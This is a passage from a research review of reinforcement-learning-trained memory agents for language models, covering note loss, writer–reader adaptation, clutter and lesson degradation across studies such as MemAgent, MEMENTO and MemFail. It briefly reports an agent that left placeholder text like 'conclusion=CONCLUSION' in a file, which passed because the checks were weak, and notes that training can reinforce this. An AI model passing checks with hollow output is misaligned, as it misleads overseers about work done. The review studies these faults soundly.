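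*SAGE* (2026), which trains a model to store facts as a network of linked items, found a similar gap. In a new domain, a writer trained on multi-hop questions achieved a recall of 0.609, compared with 0.833 for a writer trained on that domain. This shows that training on the target domain works better, but without a score for an untrained writer, we can't tell whether the multi-hop training helped or hurt.

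Some specialization is desirable, because notes should contain the facts of the task. Luo and colleagues tested whether they did by copying attempts when the program first cleared the conversation. One copy kept its notes, one had its notes erased, and one received notes of similar length from another task of the same type. Average success fell by 14.1 points with no notes and by 11.5 points with another task's notes. If the notes had contained only general advice, those from another task should have worked about as well as the originals.

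### Answers in place of evidence

An agent rewarded for its answer may save the answer and discard the evidence. Huo and colleagues describe one case in which AtomMem had found all the facts it needed. It worked out the answer in its scratchpad, then updated its memory by writing the answer over entries it considered useless.

Replacing evidence with a conclusion saves space if the conclusion is correct. If it is wrong, as MemAgent's Faridabad entry was, the reader has less evidence to detect the error. The notes are also less useful for any other question. These are individual cases, and neither project counted how often conclusions replace evidence or compared the frequency before and after training.

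The notes in Luo and colleagues' shopping example also contain guesses. Before the last of the six purchases, the agent wrote that it should look for a cake topper, but the customer wanted cookies. The agent ignored its note and bought the right item.

In another of their examples, the agent was building a program to classify students' learning styles. When it had to save a continuation file, it copied the suggested headings but didn't fill in the placeholders, leaving entries such as "conclusion=CONCLUSION". The file passed because the only checks were that it had changed and was not empty. The agent later found its draft code among its other files, corrected it and completed the task. In training, a success like this reinforces writing the placeholder note along with the useful steps.

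### Does another reader gain less?

A writer and reader that train together could develop habits that suit only each other. The writer might leave out details that the reader usually guesses correctly, or use a layout that the reader has learned to interpret. In MemAgent, the same model writes and reads, so both roles change together. Memory-R1 also pairs a trained writer with a trained reader. Fei and colleagues describe the writer's contribution in Memory-R1 as "confounded with the learned reader", and they keep the reader fixed in Hy-Memory. The writer can still adapt to a fixed reader.

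Tang and colleagues come closest to testing whether the notes take whatever form the answer score rewards. They trained MemAgent and another system, HiMPO, on their set of scientific papers, then replaced each system's trained reader with an ordinary Qwen3-14B model.

| Notes | Reader | Grouping mentions, F1 | Finding relations, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | Its own | 49.9 | 19.2 |
| MemAgent | Qwen3-14B | 50.9 | 24.9 |
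| HiMPO | Its own | 43.3 | 16.5 |
| HiMPO | Qwen3-14B | 37.7 | 15.0 |

MemAgent's notes worked better with the new reader, so they were not a code that only its original reader could use. HiMPO's notes worked worse, even though the new reader was larger. They may have adapted to HiMPO's original reader, but that reader had also practiced the extraction task, and replacing it with a model that had not could lower the score whatever the notes contained. The new reader's larger size could also hide some adaptation in MemAgent's notes. Tang and colleagues report that notes from their writer, which trained with a fixed reader, helped other readers.

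Wu and colleagues made the opposite change in MemHarness. They kept the trained model that acts and had the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model rewrite the retrieved lessons for it. Success fell to 77.7% on ALFWorld and 71.8% on WebShop, below the 83.0% and 73.6% that the trained agent achieved without lessons. The ordinary model may have written guidance that the trained agent couldn't use well, or the guidance may have been bad. Giving the same guidance to an untrained agent would help distinguish these explanations.

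A model's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the notes, even when neither has been trained in memory. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B write notes on 48 invented histories and then answer questions from each other's notes. One model's accuracy was 9.91 points higher than with its own notes, and the other's was 13.28 points lower.

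These shifts nearly cancel out, which suggests that one model wrote better notes for both readers. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the required evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%. When the models recorded facts in a fixed format, changing the writer made almost no difference. A trained agent's notes could therefore gain or lose 10 points with a new reader even if training had caused no adaptation.

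*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found some evidence that memories suit the model that wrote them, again without reinforcement learning. Coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, but each model did best with its own. A test of whether reinforcement learning adapts memories to their reader has to separate the effect of training from this existing advantage.

### The missing experiment

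*ContextFact* (2026) provides a useful model for such a test. It paired each of five writers with each of five readers on LoCoMo, using models from Qwen3.5-27B to Claude Opus 5.5. Testing every combination lets researchers separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the reader and see whether particular pairs do unusually well. Changing the writer moved accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, while changing the reader moved it by 6.8 to 8.1. But these were general models, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of training writers and readers together.

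Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a memory agent before and after reinforcement learning. It would need two versions of the agent, 0 from before training and 1 from after. Each version writes notes on the same documents, and each then answers from both sets. If A(w, r) is the accuracy when version w writes and version r reads, then:

adaptation = [A(1, 1) − A(0, 1)] − [A(1, 0) − A(0, 0)]

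To measure how far note-writing and note-reading have adapted to each other, subtract the trained notes' benefit to the untrained reader from their benefit to the trained reader. Suppose the untrained agent scores 50 with its own notes and 62 with the trained agent's notes, while the trained agent scores 56 with the untrained agent's notes and 75 with its own. The trained notes add 12 points for the untrained reader and 19 for the trained one, so 7 points come from the two roles adapting to each other. Testing the notes with a reader from another model family would show whether the 12-point gain is general.

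Comparing the same two versions could also show whether training makes the notes specific to one question. Each version would take notes on a document with one question in view, then use those notes to answer a different question. Both should score lower than if they had known the second question from the start. Training has made the notes more specific only if the trained version's score drops more.

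## Are these faults caused by the training, the memory design or the model?

A trained memory agent combines a memory design, a training method and a model, and any of the three could cause a fault. To separate them, researchers have to change one and keep the other two the same, for example by running the same memory with and without reinforcement learning, training two designs in the same way, or using the same method on a larger model. These comparisons suggest that different faults have different causes. Untrained agents also lose facts and leave out important details, so training did not create those faults, and it usually reduces them. But during training, needless updates can become more common, and an agent can stop using its memory.

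### The same memory with and without training

Yu and colleagues ran MemAgent's procedure on Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning. On RULER-HQA, the untrained models' scores fell much more than the trained models' as the documents grew. On LongBench-QA, where the documents are shorter, the untrained models scored little better with the procedure than when they read the text directly, and sometimes scored worse. A model apparently needs training before taking notes improves its answers on short texts.

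Li and colleagues tested an untrained model with four times the memory space of the trained MemAgent. On texts of 896,000 tokens, the untrained model got less than a third of MemAgent's score.

Training also gave the model practice in answering this kind of question, so better memory explains only part of that gap. A document of 7,000 tokens takes only two rewrites, which leaves little chance to forget anything. At that length, the trained 7-billion-parameter agent scored 81.25%, compared with 52.34% for the plain model given the whole text. Training must therefore have improved how the model reads the articles or gives its answer. This makes the decline with length a better guide to memory than the score. Between 7,000 and 896,000 tokens, the trained 14-billion-parameter agent lost only 4.7 points and the 7-billion-parameter agent only 7.0.

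*PI-Mem* (2026) found a similar pattern in an agent that builds its notes over several turns by selecting and merging what it has read. Reinforcement learning helped little at 8,000 tokens but more as the text got longer. Before training, extra turns could add noise or overwrite useful evidence. Sheng and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter GRU-Mem with and without reinforcement learning. Training helped on most tasks, especially the harder ones. This supports the same conclusion but doesn't show what happened to the notes.

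Training therefore reduces the loss of facts in an overwrite memory but doesn't eliminate it, as the Mumbai case shows. It is less clear how much of the benefit requires reinforcement learning. In *Memory as Action* (2025), an agent that edits its own context scored 0.591 on tasks with several objectives after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.485 for a version trained only on examples. In Memory-R1, the same two kinds of training produced nearly equal results for one of the two models.

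### Faults that training can create

*MEMENTO* (2026) provides evidence that reinforcement learning can reduce a useful behavior, restarting, in which the agent condenses its history and continues in a fresh context window. One version of the agent learned from examples before reinforcement learning, and another did not. Both began reinforcement learning with similar accuracy, but the version without examples restarted far less often as training went on. The other version kept restarting, and its accuracy was 15% higher by the end.

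Both versions had the same memory design and the same reward, so the difference came from what the model had learned beforehand. Unlike the agent that never learned to use AgeMem's tools, the agent in *MEMENTO* lost a behavior it already had. The examples may also have taught the first version to write better summaries, which could explain part of the accuracy gap.

Clutter provides a second case. Without a separate reward for its update decisions, GRU-Mem lost much of its restraint during training.

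What the training rewards also matters. *MemTrain* kept the memory procedure the same and compared training on the final prediction alone with training that added a second objective for finding and keeping critical information. Adding the second objective raised the average score from 63.28% to 70.31%, with gains at every text length. In a third version, the second objective remained but no longer affected the reward for the main task. That agent beat the one trained on the final prediction alone on texts of up to 56,000 tokens, but its performance got significantly worse on longer texts.

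Training the parts of a memory system separately can also lower performance. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), one agent maintains a memory bank and answers questions from it. When the two skills were trained separately, the average score was 11.2 points lower than with joint training. Memory-R1 also trains its two models separately, which may prevent the writer and reader from learning to work together. But it is a different system, so it might not gain as much from joint training.

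### Changing the design

Shi and colleagues compared MemAgent, which overwrites its memory, with their own ReMemR1, which can search its old notes. They tested both on Qwen2.5-3B with and without reinforcement learning. Without it, both agents' scores dropped sharply as the number of documents grew. The untrained ReMemR1 did about 6% better than MemAgent above 800 documents, but worse below 800 because the model did not reliably follow ReMemR1's more complicated instructions. With training, ReMemR1 did better at most lengths.

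The value of a memory design therefore depends on the model's skill. Searching old notes helps once repeated rewriting has lost information, but only if the model can use the search effectively. This may also be why Ji and colleagues' results for ReMemR1 were so mixed, since their agent often sent useless queries even after training.

Some design changes help without any training. When Li and colleagues divided an untrained model's memory into blocks, the model kept far more of the answers it had recorded, so rewriting the whole memory at every step was a major cause of the lost answers.

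The timing of memory operations also matters. *Memory as Action* compared its trained agent, which decides when to edit its context, with a rule that edits it every five turns. The rule kept the context short but lowered accuracy, especially on complex tasks. In *PI-Mem*, removing the step that selects observations let irrelevant ones accumulate, and removing the step that merges them left the evidence in fragments. Each change lowered accuracy, especially on very long texts.

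### Four memory systems without this training

Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, tested memory systems that follow written instructions instead of learning through reinforcement learning. They chose Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem, gave each a set of conversations to store, and then had GPT-5-mini answer questions from the entries it retrieved. A judge model checked every entry needed for an answer, in this order:

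1. If the memory contains no trace of the fact, it is a storage failure.
2. If the fact is there but a critical detail is missing, it is a summary failure.
3. If the entry is sound but the search did not return it, it is a retrieval failure.
4. If the search returned it and the answer is still wrong, it is a reasoning failure.

The test has 692 questions, and its tasks aim at different weaknesses.

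| Task | Example | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a condition | Thorne builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10 | Summary |
| Several facts that are all true | A user likes fedoras, beanies and bucket hats | Retrieval |
| Details about a person | Yuki Tanaka can't eat shellfish | Summary; storage for Mem0 |
| Chains of facts | Carlos loves rainy afternoons, which lead him to bake banana bread, which he posts photos of | Retrieval |

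In the first example, the stored entries mentioned the clockwork figures and a chart of Thorne's motivation, but not the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start building at 5 out of 10, the model gave a vague answer instead of "no". For the question about Carlos, the search returned only the first fact in the chain.

The failures were mostly in the memory systems, not in the model that answered. People checked a sample of 100 answers by hand. These answers depended on 364 entries, of which 56 had storage failures, 52 had summary failures, 106 had retrieval failures and none had reasoning failures. Garg and colleagues used this sample to test the judge, which agreed with the human labels 98.4% of the time. The counts are not failure rates for the whole benchmark.

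The results for Mem0 are the most relevant to trained memory banks, because Memory-R1 has the same operations. Mem0 stored short, compatible preferences accurately, although Garg and colleagues had expected that a system might treat them as contradictions and overwrite one with another, as the untrained manager did with Buddy and Scout. Mem0's main weakness was with longer descriptions, for which it issued too few operations to record every detail. Training could therefore raise a manager's score by teaching it to record more, even if wrong deletions were rare before training.

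To find out how many errors come from condensing the text, Garg and colleagues also tested a method that stores every conversation word for word and searches the stored text. This method can't cause storage or summary failures, and it did best on facts with conditions. It did worst on chains and on sets of compatible facts, because nothing linked the separate conversations. It often beat at least one of the four systems but almost never all of them. Condensing text loses details, but it can also make related facts easier to find.

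A language model generated the test material, so the conversations may be less varied than real ones. Garg and colleagues did not test a manager trained with reinforcement learning, although their method works with any system that can store a conversation, search its entries and list them.

### Repeated rewriting by GPT-5.4

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* shows how much harm rewriting can do without any memory training. The researchers used ARC-AGI-style puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule that turns one colored grid into another. They started with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time, had it rewrite the general lessons in its memory after each one, and tested it on the same puzzles again.

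The abstract mistakenly states that GPT-5.4 then failed on 54% of them. In the results, its accuracy fell to about 54%, so it failed on about 46%. The project's web page contains both versions.

The drop from 100% also exaggerates the harm. The researchers chose puzzles that the model had solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail the next time by chance. Over ten repetitions, which give a fairer comparison, accuracy on the 19 puzzles averaged 55.8% when the model updated its lessons after each puzzle and 70.0% when it wrote them from all the solutions at once. The researchers also ran the test on 33 puzzles that the model solved at least half the time without a memory.

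| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

If the model can solve a puzzle half the time, it has about a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row, so bad luck can't explain 13 unsolved puzzles. Average accuracy can also hide a fault. In the middle row, accuracy barely changed after one pass, but the model solved 22 puzzles about 83% of the time and never solved the other 11, so the lessons helped with some puzzles and kept the model from solving others.

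The project page for *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* gives an example of a lesson deteriorating. GPT-5-mini wrote a lesson for a puzzle about recoloring the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size", but after 50 rounds the lesson referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader could no longer tell that the attribute was size.

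Another experiment tested the model on 50 new puzzles of the same types. It scored 38.6% without a memory and 76.6% with the original solutions in view. With its rewritten lessons, after 400 updates, it scored 43.2%, a gain about an eighth as large as the original solutions gave. When it updated the lessons after every 32 puzzles instead of after each one, it scored 59.0%. The model and the solutions were the same, so the frequency of rewriting accounts for much of the loss.

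The researchers ruled out text length as the main cause, because filling the context with up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points. Part of the damage came from how heavily the model relied on its notes. Instructions found by an automatic search raised accuracy with the damaged lessons from 47.9% to 66.3%, and they told the model to treat the lessons as tentative hints. A similar warning might have kept MemAgent from answering Faridabad.

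These figures show that a strong model can ruin its own notes without reinforcement learning, but they don't predict how often a trained agent loses a name or a date. The lessons are general rules, which can become too vague to use while remaining true, whereas MemAgent's notes record facts for one question.

### Do larger models avoid the faults?

The same study gave four frontier models full control of their memory through OpenCode, a coding agent. They could inspect, revise and delete notes. The table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles they solved.

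| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline is likely by chance, because the third column shows the best of several tests. But two of the models finished below their scores without a memory, and one finished with the same score as without one. Only Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited after 400 updates. Greater ability did not prevent the problem, since GPT-5.5, which had the least to gain, solved five fewer puzzles with its final notes than without a memory.

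Garg and colleagues also found that using a stronger model in a memory system did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, partly because such models can write entries that are too long.

Other comparisons favor stronger models. In the test by Ji and colleagues, Qwen-Max scored far higher than a 4-billion-parameter model when both used MemAgent's procedure without memory training. A stronger model is probably better at recognizing and copying a fact when it can see the question. In the puzzle study and *MemFail*, the model writing the memory could not see the next question, so it had less guidance on which details to keep.

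Among trained agents, model size seems to matter most when models are small. Sheng and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter version of MemAgent averaged 12 points less on multi-hop questions than the 7-billion version. In the original study, however, the 7- and 14-billion versions scored within about three points of each other at every length, and the 7-billion version did slightly better on the longest documents. In web tasks, the advantage of append-only memory over overwrite memory halved when the model grew from 9 to 27 billion parameters. Larger models may manage an overwrite memory better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

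Training can also make up for a model's small size. Hy-Memory's 30-billion-parameter writer produced notes about as useful as those of Claude Opus 5. That comparison measured answers, so it doesn't show whether the two models make the same mistakes.

### Shared data and rerun baselines

Many of these results are not fully independent, because the agents were trained on related data. MemAgent's main training data came from HotpotQA, Sheng and colleagues reused that data for GRU-Mem, and *PI-Mem* also trained on synthetic questions based on HotpotQA. An agent trained on this kind of data learns to ignore most of what it reads, which works poorly for summarizing a report or following a long negotiation.

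Comparisons between systems often depend on one team's rerun of another team's method, and the results can differ from the original. Averaged over eight lengths up to 896,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter MemAgent scored 78.91% on RULER-HQA in the original study and 76.07% in the comparison by Sheng and colleagues. GRU-Mem scored 76.37% with its exit gate, which is higher than the rerun but lower than the original. With 6,400 articles, MemAgent scored lower in the original study (71.88%) than in the test by Shi and colleagues (75.8%). Differences of two or three points are therefore weak evidence that one design is better, unless the same team trained both versions several times.

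The trained research agents discussed here have at most about 30 billion parameters, and most of the comparisons measure accuracy instead of counting faults. The evidence from commercial products is even more limited. Cursor reports that training halved the error from summarizing, which is encouraging, but the figure is relative, so we can't tell from it how often the coding model loses a fact, keeps a false one or fills its summary with irrelevant text.
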